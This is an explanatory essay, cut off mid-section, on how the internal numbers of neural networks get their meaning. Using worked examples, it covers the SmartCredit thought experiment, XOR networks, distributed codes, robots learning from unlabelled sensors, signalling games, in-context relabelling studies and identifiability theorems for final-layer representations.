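# How Numbers in a Neural Network Get Their Meaning, and How Interpretability Recovers It

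## What the numbers in a neural network are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. These programs recognise faces, translate text, run chatbots and score loan applications. Before a network can process a photograph or a sentence, somebody has to write it as numbers, and somebody attaches labels such as "cat" or "high risk" to the numbers that come out. Between the input and the output, the program computes other numbers, often millions. Researchers call these activations, and nobody labels them. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what, if anything, activations stand for.

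The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, introduce the problem with an invented bank. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage online and gives the bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. Within minutes, the bank refuses her application. Her credit score is 550, which is very poor. A neural network named SmartCredit produced the score, and no human took part in the decision.

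Lucie asks what 550 means, and the bank replies that it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that. Finally, she points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means and what it has to do with her score.

The bank's staff can explain entries in the input, Lucie's file of about 100,000 integers: one is her number of Twitter followers, and another is the number of times she has "liked" commercial posts on Facebook. Designers chose that encoding before the network computed anything. The bank cannot explain the number 13,483. It insists that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole has meaning. Lucie doubts that steps with no connection to credit-worthiness could add up to a judgement about it, so she asks only whether the judgement was based on her low income, the late card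 payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows. The bank can find each of these in the input list, but it cannot tell her how SmartCredit weighs them.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is built from neurons, also called units. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, and every neuron feeds every neuron in the following layer, which makes 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 connections, each with its own weight. In the story a neuron passes on a list of numbers, whereas in most real networks it passes on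 only one. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant, but the activations differ. The 13,483 is an activation from Lucie's case.

A much smaller network can report whether two switches are in the same position or in different ones. Let x₁ be 1 if the left switch is up and 0 if it is down, and let x₂ encode the right switch in the same way. This is the "exclusive or" problem, a classic test because a network that connects its inputs straight to its output cannot solve it. It needs hidden units, meaning units that are neither inputs nor outputs. Teaching material from Wellesley College solves the problem with two of them:

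h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Add two outputs, with the labels "different" and "same", and give them these scores:

score of "different" = 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1

score of "same" = −2h₁ + 4h₂ + 1

With the left switch up and the right one down, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so "different" scores 1 and "same" scores −1. A function called softmax turns such scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

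probability of output i = e^(score i) / Σⱼ e^(score j)

For the scores 1 and −1, the powers of e are 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 3.086, gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the raw scores by their sum would not work, because scores can be negative (University of Washington, *Neural Networks* lecture). In this example they also add up to zero, so the division would be undefined.

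| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Score of "different" | Score of "same" | Probability of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |

Whoever wired the switches decided that a 1 in the first place means "left switch up", and whoever wrote the labels decided which score goes with the word "different". Nobody has to decide what the hidden numbers mean. The weights show that h₁ counts the switches that are up and that h₂ is above zero only when both are, but the network would work equally well if nobody knew this.

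### Training and who gives the outputs their meaning

Engineers do not choose the weights of a real network by hand. They start with small random weights, feed in examples for which they know the desired output, and measure the error. A usual measure is half the squared difference between each actual output y and its target d, summed over all outputs and all examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The training program then works out, for every weight, how E would change if that weight grew slightly. This rate of change is the gradient ∂E/∂w. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

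change in w = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit has a single weight of 0.5, receives the input 2 and so puts out 1, while the target is 3. The error is 2 and the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With ε at 0.1 the weight rises to 0.9, the output to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.72. Repeating such steps is gradient descent. For weights deeper in the network the program works backwards from the outputs, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus, a procedure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous as back-propagation.

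The formula for E contains only outputs and targets. Hidden units have no targets, so training shapes their activations only through their effect on the outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that settling when the hidden units should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent", and the training procedure determines this. In a longer account, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), the same three researchers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, drew by hand a network for the exclusive-or problem with one hidden unit, which came on only when both inputs were on. They then trained a network of the same shape with 558 passes through the four input patterns, and its hidden unit came on only when neither input was on. Both networks solve the problem, but a person who assumed that the trained one worked like the drawn one would have misread its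 hidden unit.

SmartCredit's outputs did have targets, which were the scores that human assessors had given to millions of old cases. Its programmers trained the network to bring its outputs closer to those scores. This is the bank's best reply to Lucie's second question. The bank adds that, with other training data, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or favourite films.

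Cappelen and Dever also present the view of Alfred, an engineer who thinks the question is pointless. Alfred says that 550 means nothing in itself. It is the result of millions of calculations, the bank is right to rely on it because the software is reliable, and if anyone means anything, it is the people who write or read the labels. The philosopher in the dialogue responds with the example of SkinVision, a program that assesses photographs of moles. Suppose its programmer changes the display so that the result that used to produce "Malignancy chance = 73%" now produces a verdict of second-degree murder. If the label alone fixed the meaning, SkinVision would now be very inaccurate legal software. Alfred objects that its whole training history made it a medical detector, which concedes that a number's label can differ from what the number tracks.

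The example also leaves open whether training history determines what a number means. SmartCredit was trained to match the opinions of past assessors, so 550 may track what an assessor would have said about Lucie rather than whether she would repay the loan. Philosophers have rival theories of what determines the meaning in such cases. Training history provides even less evidence about what 13,483 means, because nobody wrote a label for it and no old case file contained a correct value.

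### Words as numbers

Today's chatbots are built on language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that these models work with tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Every token has an arbitrary index number. Token 5,000 is not greater than token 4,999 in any linguistic sense. The model therefore uses the index only to look up a row in a table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding, and the model computes with those numbers. According to the online course page *The Embedding Layer*, the table in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each, or about 525 million numbers. They start out random and are set by training, so a designer can look up which row belongs to "roses" but did not choose any of the numbers in it.

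At the output, the model reverses this step. The unembedding holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's list, entry by entry, with its final activation and adds up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "so long and thanks for" lead to a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The designers' list of tokens fixes which word each index stands for at the input and output, while training determines everything from the embedding to the final activation.

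An early experiment shows what training can put into such lists. Rumelhart and colleagues taught a network facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family had twelve members, and the two family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to switch on the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate Colin's nationality or parents. Each person's unit connected to six hidden units, so each person had a list of six weights, in effect a small embedding.

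The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and then got the other four right. The researchers examined the weights and found that one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network learned these distinctions without being given them, because they helped it identify the right relatives. The researchers did have advantages that Lucie's bank lacks. They knew the family trees, they had only six units to inspect, and they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each change so that unhelpful weights would approach zero and the rest would be easier to interpret.

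### Local and distributed codes

The input layer of the family network had one unit per person. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. The six hidden units formed a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

A local code needs eight units to represent eight arbitrary items. Three units that can each be on or off are just enough, because together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to pass eight patterns through a hidden layer of three units and reproduce them at the output. The last column of the table shows the code that training produced.

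| Item | One unit each | Plain binary | Code after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000000 | 000 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 01000000 | 001 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 00100000 | 010 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 00010000 | 011 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 00001000 | 100 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 00000100 | 101 | 0.5, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 00000010 | 110 | 1, 0, 0.5 |
| 8 | 00000001 | 111 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

The trained network used half-values as well as zeros and ones, so a plain binary code cannot fully describe it. No single unit identifies an item. The middle unit is on for items 2, 3, 4 and 5, which have nothing in common, so listing them describes the unit accurately but doesn't give it a useful name. Yet the three units together identify every item without error. SmartCredit's bank may therefore be right that 13,483 means nothing by itself but wrong that only the whole network means anything. A group of numbers much smaller than the network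 may have a definite meaning when read together.

The most obvious gain from a distributed code is capacity. Thirty on-off units can represent more than a billion items as patterns, but only 30 if each item has its own unit. Hinton and colleagues found a related gain in precision. Suppose n units record the position of a dot, and each unit is on whenever the dot is inside its own circular zone of radius r. The overall pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and the dot crosses more edges when the zones are wide and overlap. For a position with k dimensions, the precision grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the overall pattern 32 times more precise, even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. The scheme fails when many dots crowd together, because the pattern no longer shows which dots are present. Plain binary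 has a severe form of the same weakness, since switching on the codes for items 2 and 3 (001 and 010) together gives 011, the code for item 4.

The other gain is generalisation. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise their estimate that gorillas do. Hinton and colleagues explain that a network can do this without an extra mechanism, because it stores the new fact by adjusting the connections that lead out of all the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the adjustment also applies to gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, so the liking for onions becomes limited to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit.

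This works only if similar items have similar patterns, which is not true of the eight-item codes in the table. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term covers two competing strategies. For example, a network could represent sixteen coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes, with eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square then switches on "red" and "square". Olah calls this composition. It supports generalisation, since whatever the network stores about red applies to every red thing, and a person can read it one unit at a time. Four on-off units are also enough for sixteen items, but then no unit has to stand for a colour or a shape. This is the dense extreme of what Olah calls superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. More capacity therefore tends to mean less generalisation,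 although a network can mix the two strategies if few features are present at once.

All this makes the network harder to read. With a local code, the reader only has to find out when each unit turns on. With a compositional code, the reader needs one name per unit, which would be at most 128 names for a layer of SmartCredit if its neurons were simple on-off units. With a fully dense code, the same layer would have 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, a 39-digit number, and naming one pattern may not help the reader name the next.

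Removing a unit to see what the network loses may not help much either. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to 20 arbitrary "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which served many words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the network got several words wrong slightly more often but did not lose any word entirely. It made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those it gave the exact meaning of another word.

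## How a learner works out what its own inputs and outputs do

Lucie's bank could look up what each entry in the input list stood for, but some programs start without that information. They receive numbers from unknown sources and send numbers to unknown destinations. They can still work out a good deal about both from regularities, such as which inputs rise and fall together and which inputs change after which outputs.

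### A robot with unlabelled sensors and motors

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) describes a learning program that controls a simulated robot in a 6-by-4-metre room. At each time step the program receives 29 numbers and sends back two. It has no information about what any of these numbers do, except that nothing changes while both outgoing numbers are zero.

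The designers know more than the learner about what these numbers do. The first 24 numbers give the distance to the nearest object in 24 directions around the robot, up to one metre. The 21st sensor is broken and always gives 0.2. The 25th number is the battery voltage, and the last four form a compass. The two output numbers set the speeds of the right and left treads, which work like those of a tank.

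The program begins by driving at random. It picks a pair of motor numbers, holds them for one second, and picks another pair. After five minutes it has 3,000 readings from every sensor, and it compares each pair of sensors in two ways. The first measure is the average gap between their readings:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

If one sensor reads 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 while another reads 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and d₁ is about 0.07. The second measure ignores timing and compares how often each sensor gives each value. The program divides the range of values into 50 intervals, finds the share of time fᵢ(l) that sensor i spends in interval l, and computes

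d₂(i, j) = ½ Σₗ |fᵢ(l) − fⱼ(l)|

Sensors that point in nearly the same direction have a small d₁, because they usually face the same wall. Sensors of the same kind have a small d₂, because their values have a similar spread. A touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 has a very different spread from a light sensor, so the d₂ between them is large.

The program treats two sensors as similar if they are close on both measures. Two sensors are close if the distance between them is less than twice the distance from either one to its own nearest neighbour. By this test the front sensor was similar to the two sensors on each side of it, but not to the ones at the back. The program then joins chains of similar sensors into groups, so the front and back sensors end up together through the sensors between them. One group contained all 23 working distance sensors and nothing else. The broken sensor, the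 battery and the four compass numbers each stayed alone, so the method did not detect that the compass numbers belong together.

To find the layout of the group, the program looks for a position pᵢ for each sensor such that the distance between any two positions equals their d₁. An exact solution for 23 sensors can need 22 dimensions. A statistical technique called metric scaling finds one and ranks its dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for. The program cuts the list at the steepest drop, which in this case left two dimensions. It then moves the points little by little to reduce the remaining error:

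E = ½ Σ (‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − d₁(i, j))²

The points settled into a ring, with the sensors in the right order and a gap at the place of the broken one.

Once the sensors have positions, the program can detect movement across them. If the readings increase towards the right of some point on the ring and the reading at that point is falling, the whole pattern is moving to the right. The program measures this movement by multiplying the rate of change over time by the slope between neighbouring sensors and reversing the sign. It tries each of 32 pairs of motor numbers many times, in different places, and averages the movement that follows each pair. Principal component analysis then finds a few basic patterns that combine to give the 32 results.

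In the strongest pattern, everything slid around the ring, as happens when the robot turns. The second strongest was the pattern for driving forward. The motor pair that best produced the first pattern was (−0.66, 0.74), which runs the treads in opposite directions, and the best pair for the second was (0.74, 0.68), which runs both forward. No motor pair matched the weaker patterns. The program therefore replaced its two tread controls with one for turning and one for advancing. Pierce and Kuipers also tried a robot whose two motor numbers directly set turning and advancing, and the program found the same two controls.

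The program then learned to follow walls, treating the smallest distance reading as a quantity it could raise, lower or hold steady. Its model of the sensors and motors still worked after Pierce and Kuipers moved the robot to a T-shaped room.

All of this assumes that readings mostly change smoothly across space and time, that nothing moves except the robot, and that the motors' effects are roughly proportional to the motor numbers. The simulated sensors also had no noise. The mathematics was built into the program, including the two distance measures and the search for a spatial layout.

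The regularities that the program uses depend on the surroundings as well as the sensors, so unusual surroundings can mislead it about the sensors. In a corridor half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often gave similar readings because both faced a nearby wall. Metric scaling then needed four dimensions instead of two, the ring did not appear, and the program identified three basic movements, although the robot has only two. In a circular room, the program identified turning and advancing correctly but could not learn to follow the wall, because even a short drive alongside a curved wall changes the distance to it. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later called the original result a solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem. They planned to test the method on physical robots, whose sonar sensors make systematic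 errors when sound bounces off smooth surfaces.

### Language models without a fixed vocabulary

Text has regularities in which symbols repeat and which follow which, though it has no smooth space for a learner to map. An ordinary language model uses the same table of embeddings for every text. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) replaces this table with random lists of numbers. Each token gets a new list for each text, which is used wherever the token occurs, both at the input and in scoring the output. The model can therefore learn the regularities of English, but in each new text it has to work out which list stands for which token.

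Such a model must give the same probability to any two texts that differ only by a consistent swap of symbols. With single letters as tokens, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally likely. Huang and colleagues illustrate how context can show which symbol is which, using a language that has only two sentences, "babbbb" and "ababab". After "aba", the text could be the second sentence as written or the first with its letters swapped, so the model gives "a" and "b" equal chances of coming next. If the next letter is "b", the text becomes "abab". Swapping its letters gives "baba", which begins neither sentence, so the text must be as written and the next letter must be "a".

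The same reasoning works for a full language. Let π be a possible assignment of symbols to real tokens. The ideal model weighs every assignment by how well it fits the text so far:

P′(next symbol) = Σπ P(next symbol, if π is right) × P(π, given the text so far)

Huang and colleagues proved that these predictions approach those of a model that knows the true assignment. For a vocabulary of d tokens, the average difference between the two is almost certain to fall below ε once the text has about d/ε⁴ tokens, ignoring some slower-growing factors. Doubling the vocabulary therefore requires about twice as much text, and halving ε requires about 16 times as much. The model need not identify every symbol for this to hold, because each new token either helps rule out wrong assignments or is predicted nearly the same way under all the remaining ones.

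The theorem describes an ideal calculation that already includes full knowledge of the language. Huang and colleagues also trained a real network of 150 million parameters (weights and biases), with single characters as tokens. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. The gap closed much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because most tokens hardly repeat in such a short text.

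The network was also good at substitution ciphers, in which each letter stands for another. Huang and colleagues trained a probe on its final activations to find which letter it had in effect assigned to each symbol. By the end of a 512-character text, the cipher key recovered by the probe was 99.6% correct on average over 1,000 texts. In one test they replaced every "b" with "z" in a story about a man who loses his "zat". Early in the story the probe gave "b", "h", "c" and "m" as the main candidates, since "bat", "hat", "cat" and "mat" would all fit. Phrases such as "zy wind" and "flew zackward" then narrowed them down to "b".

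In this experiment the network could rely on its knowledge of English. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network on equations whose symbols had no fixed meaning. In an equation such as "dc = c", each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, like the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence assigned the 16 letters to elements at random. The network reached near-perfect accuracy, even on equations that it could not copy from earlier in the sequence and on eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

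Todd and colleagues then built test sequences that each required a particular strategy. For example, if "dc = c" appears, d must be the element that changes nothing, like zero in addition, so "dp" must equal p. With 50 equations to read, the network solved 99% of such cases, which means it found d's role in the equations, and that role is all there is to know about d. It also solved 97% of the cases that required eliminating wrong answers, but only 60% of those that required chaining several equations.

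Random assignments force a network to look for roles. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what happens when a network can instead memorize which token goes where. Their networks were given a three-token example of the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a second example of the same pattern. In some training sets, any token could serve as A or B, while in others, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. Both kinds of training led to nearly perfect scores on similar problems. When Li and Webb then swapped the tokens' roles, networks trained on fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, because they had learned which token goes where instead of the pattern. Networks with a larger vocabulary succeeded even after training on fixed roles.

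Ordinary language models have fixed embeddings, but they can adjust to some extent when words take on new roles. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the words in product reviews with unrelated ones. They showed models 20 solved examples, then asked whether another review was positive. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.3% of the time when each replaced word always had the same substitute, and 64.7% of the time when the same words got a new random substitute at each occurrence. The unchanged words were the same in both conditions, so the gap measures what the model gained from working out the substitutions. Similar but mostly smaller gains appeared in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

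Familiar words can even take on a layout like that of the robot's sensors. *ICLR* (2025), a study of how context changes a model's representations, placed familiar words on a grid or a ring and gave models the sequence of words visited on a random walk between neighbours. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that, as the walk gets longer, the activations for neighbouring words generally become more alike and their arrangement comes to match the grid. It also reports that the models have trouble using this arrangement for other tasks. Finding a layout in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model can use it.

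### Signals that start with no meaning

The robot could learn what its motor numbers did because the treads always responded to them in the same way. But a signal to another learner has no fixed effect, because it depends on what that learner does with the signal. According to *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, the philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this situation in 1969 to explain how words can have meaning by convention.

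In the simplest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both win if the act matches the state. The sender and receiver each have four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairs. The table shows how often each pair wins.

| Sender | Receiver: A → 1, B → 2 | Receiver: A → 2, B → 1 | Receiver: always 1 | Receiver: always 2 |
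|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → A, 2 → B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 → B, 2 → A | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two pairs always win, and they use opposite codes. Nothing about the signals favours either code, and players who could talk beforehand would pick one.

*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, studies two players who cannot talk and who learn only from winning. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B, and draws from it to choose a signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2, and draws from it to choose a response. Each player then puts back the ball it drew, and adds another of the same kind only if they won.

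Suppose the first round has state 2, signal A and act 2. The players win, and the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, so the chance of sending A in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of answering A with act 2 also rises to 2/3. Both changes make another win with the same code more likely. Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of rounds won approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. Chance favours one code in the early rounds, and the learning rule then reinforces it.

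Learning does not always work as well in larger or less balanced games. Huttegger and colleagues describe evolutionary versions of the game in which one state is more common than the other. Some populations settle on always choosing the act for the common state, whatever the signal. If that state occurs 90% of the time, they win 90% of the time without communicating. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) shows that the average payoff converges in urn-style learning with any number of states and signals, but that the final code can be imperfect. It may have synonyms, with several signals for one state, or bottlenecks, with one signal for several states.

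### Changing the meaning of a trained model's answers

A trained language model already has associations from its training text, such as the one between the word "positive" and praise. Researchers can test how strong this association is by putting examples with unusual labels in the prompt. Anything the model learns from these examples is called in-context learning, because its weights do not change.

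In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt's examples, so that praise was labelled "negative" and criticism "positive". They scored the answers by the original meanings, so a model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Smaller models largely kept to the original meanings. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the Flan-PaLM versions, which had extra training in following instructions, matched the reversed labels no more often than random guessing would. When Wei and colleagues used labels unrelated to the task, "foo" and "bar", the largest models did nearly as well as with normal labels, but small ones did much worse.

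Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on examples with reversed labels. After eight film reviews labelled this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label 52.6% of the time and the normal one 47.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot redefine their labels, mainly because their "override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do on these reviews. The percentages are better evidence, and they show that eight examples disrupted the normal labelling without establishing the reversed one. The prompt also still included the instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the examples.

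Models may learn reversed labels if they are given more examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed sentiment labels, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including some that do not use the transformer design of most language models, could learn reversed labels on certain tasks.

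Examples can show a model which words count as answers and which answer goes with which input. Liu (2026) separated these two effects in *In-Context Fixation*. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters read short descriptions of animals and had to answer "dog" or "cat". Liu labelled eight examples with words drawn at random from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". In the four models tested this way, these five words together received 42–67% of the probability for the next answer, and "dog" received less than 0.2% even when it was correct. The models had adopted the new list of answers even though the labels were unrelated to the animals. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", each of the six models got at most 12% of the dogs right.

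Liu applied the unembedding to the middle layers of one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found that the right answer, "dog", scored higher than "cat" almost every time, before later layers reversed this. The model's output was therefore a poor guide to what it had computed about the animal.

### What an outsider still has to supply

Pierce and Kuipers ran the same learning program on a simulated camera with 25 light sensors, which slid and turned above a photograph of a coastline. The program arranged the sensors in a grid and found the three ways the camera could move. Nothing in the grid or the earlier ring shows that the grid's sensors measure light and the ring's measure distance. A map built from distances between sensors also fits equally well after it is rotated or mirrored, so someone who can see the robot has to add which sensor is at the front and which way round the ring runs.

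The cipher experiment needed similar help. The network worked out how each symbol behaves in English, but the probe could print the letter "b" only because Huang and colleagues had trained it on the true letters. In the signalling game, the players can agree on a code without help, but an observer must see the states or the acts as well as the string of As and Bs to tell which of the two codes they reached. With relabelled prompts, the person who writes the examples supplies the connection between inputs and answers, and the model has to pick it up. In all these cases the learner recovers roles and relations, but philosophers disagree about whether relations alone could determine what a symbol refers to.

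## Why the same behaviour can rest on different internal codes

In the signalling game, the players can win every round with either of two opposite codes, and chance decides which one they end up with. A neural network allows more such alternatives, because engineers can change its internal numbers in several ways without changing any output. The training error E depends only on outputs and targets, so it is the same for all these versions of the network.

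### Changes that leave every output the same

The simplest way to change a network's internal code without changing its behaviour is to reorder the hidden units. If an engineer swaps the two hidden units of the exclusive-or network and moves their weights with them, the network computes the same scores. A layer of 128 units, like those in SmartCredit, has 128 × 127 × … × 1 possible orders, a 216-digit number. Neuron 57 in one trained network therefore has no particular connection to neuron 57 in another.

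An engineer can also rescale a ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's total by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c:

ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z)

The engineer can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. In the exclusive-or network, h₁ becomes ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂), and the score of "different" becomes 0.2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1. With one switch up, h₁ is now 10 instead of 1, but it still adds 2 to the score. If the 13,483 in Lucie's case came from a ReLU unit, the same kind of rescaling could turn it into 134.83 while her credit score stayed at 550. The size of an activation is informative only when compared with the unit's outgoing weights or with its activations on other inputs.

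Blending two hidden units usually changes the outputs, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. If the units' inputs total 1 and −2, adding the totals and then applying the ReLU gives 0, but applying the ReLU to each total and then adding gives 1. This makes single neurons special in a way that arbitrary blends are not, although it does not show that each neuron stands for something.

No ReLU stands between the final activation and the output scores, so blending is harmless there. Let f be the final activation for some input and g the unembedding of some output. With f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3), the score is

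f · g = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

Now double the first coordinate of f and halve the second, and do the opposite to g. This gives f′ = (4, 0.5) and g′ = (0.5, 6), and the score is

f′ · g′ = 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5

The coordinates can also be mixed. Replace the first coordinate of f with the sum of both, which gives (3, 1), and subtract the first coordinate of g from its second, which gives (1, 2). The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 once more. In general, an engineer can apply any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect can be undone, to every final activation, as long as every unembedding gets the matching correction:

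f′ = A f and g′ = A⁻ᵀ g, so that f′ · g′ = f · g

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged.

Such a change can alter both the angles between activations and their relative distances. The arrows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles, but the first change turns them into (4, 0.5) and (−2, 1), which are about 146 degrees apart. The point (1, 0) is nearer to (0, 0) than (0, 1.5) is, but the same change moves them to (2, 0) and (0, 0.75), so the second is now nearer. The outputs alone therefore do not guarantee that two inputs have similar final activations.

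Adding the same list of numbers to every unembedding also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It shifts every score for a given input by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 3, for example, give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as scores of 1 and −1.

### When the outputs determine the code

For many networks, the final activation is identifiable up to these linear changes, meaning that the outputs determine everything else about it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the result. It covers any model that computes the probability p(y | x) of each output y for an input x by applying softmax to the scores f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the unembedding. Language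 models such as GPT-2 and ordinary classifiers both have this form. If two such models have final activations of the same length M and give the same probability to every output for every input, and at least one of them meets a "diversity" condition, then a single invertible matrix A converts the final activations of one model into those of the other for all inputs, and A⁻ᵀ converts the differences between unembeddings.

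The diversity condition requires the model to use all M dimensions. For a reference input x₀ and a reference output y₀, there must be M inputs whose differences f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. There must also be M outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, so the model needs more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet for such models.

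The theorem holds because each output probability gives information about the final activation f(x). The logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) equals f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)), so the probabilities and the unembeddings g give one weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x) for each output y other than y₀. M independent sums determine all M coordinates.

Suppose M = 2 and the reference output has the unembedding (0, 0). Two other outputs have the unembeddings (1, 3) and (1, 0), and their log-ratios for some input are 5 and 2. The second log-ratio equals the first coordinate of f, so that coordinate is 2. The first log-ratio equals the first coordinate plus three times the second, so the second coordinate is 1. In an equivalent model with the unembeddings (0.5, 6) and (0.5, 0), the same log-ratios give f = (4, 0.5). The unembeddings are the coefficients in these equations and do not depend on the input,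 so the same matrix converts one model's f into the other's for every input.

The exclusive-or network fails the condition. It has two hidden units, but its two outputs give only one independent difference between unembeddings. Its probabilities depend on h₁ and h₂ only through 2h₁ − 4h₂. The pairs (1, 0) and (3, 1) give the same scores, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of output data.

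The theorem also covers only the final activation. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. The exclusive-or networks that Rumelhart and colleagues drew and trained show how different earlier layers can be, because rescaling one network's hidden unit cannot turn it into the other's.

### Almost equal outputs

Two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. It would be reassuring if almost equal outputs implied almost equivalent codes, but Nielsen and colleagues proved that they do not. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

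KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p′(y)), summed over all outputs y

They then averaged it over inputs. It is zero when the two models' probabilities p and p′ are identical.

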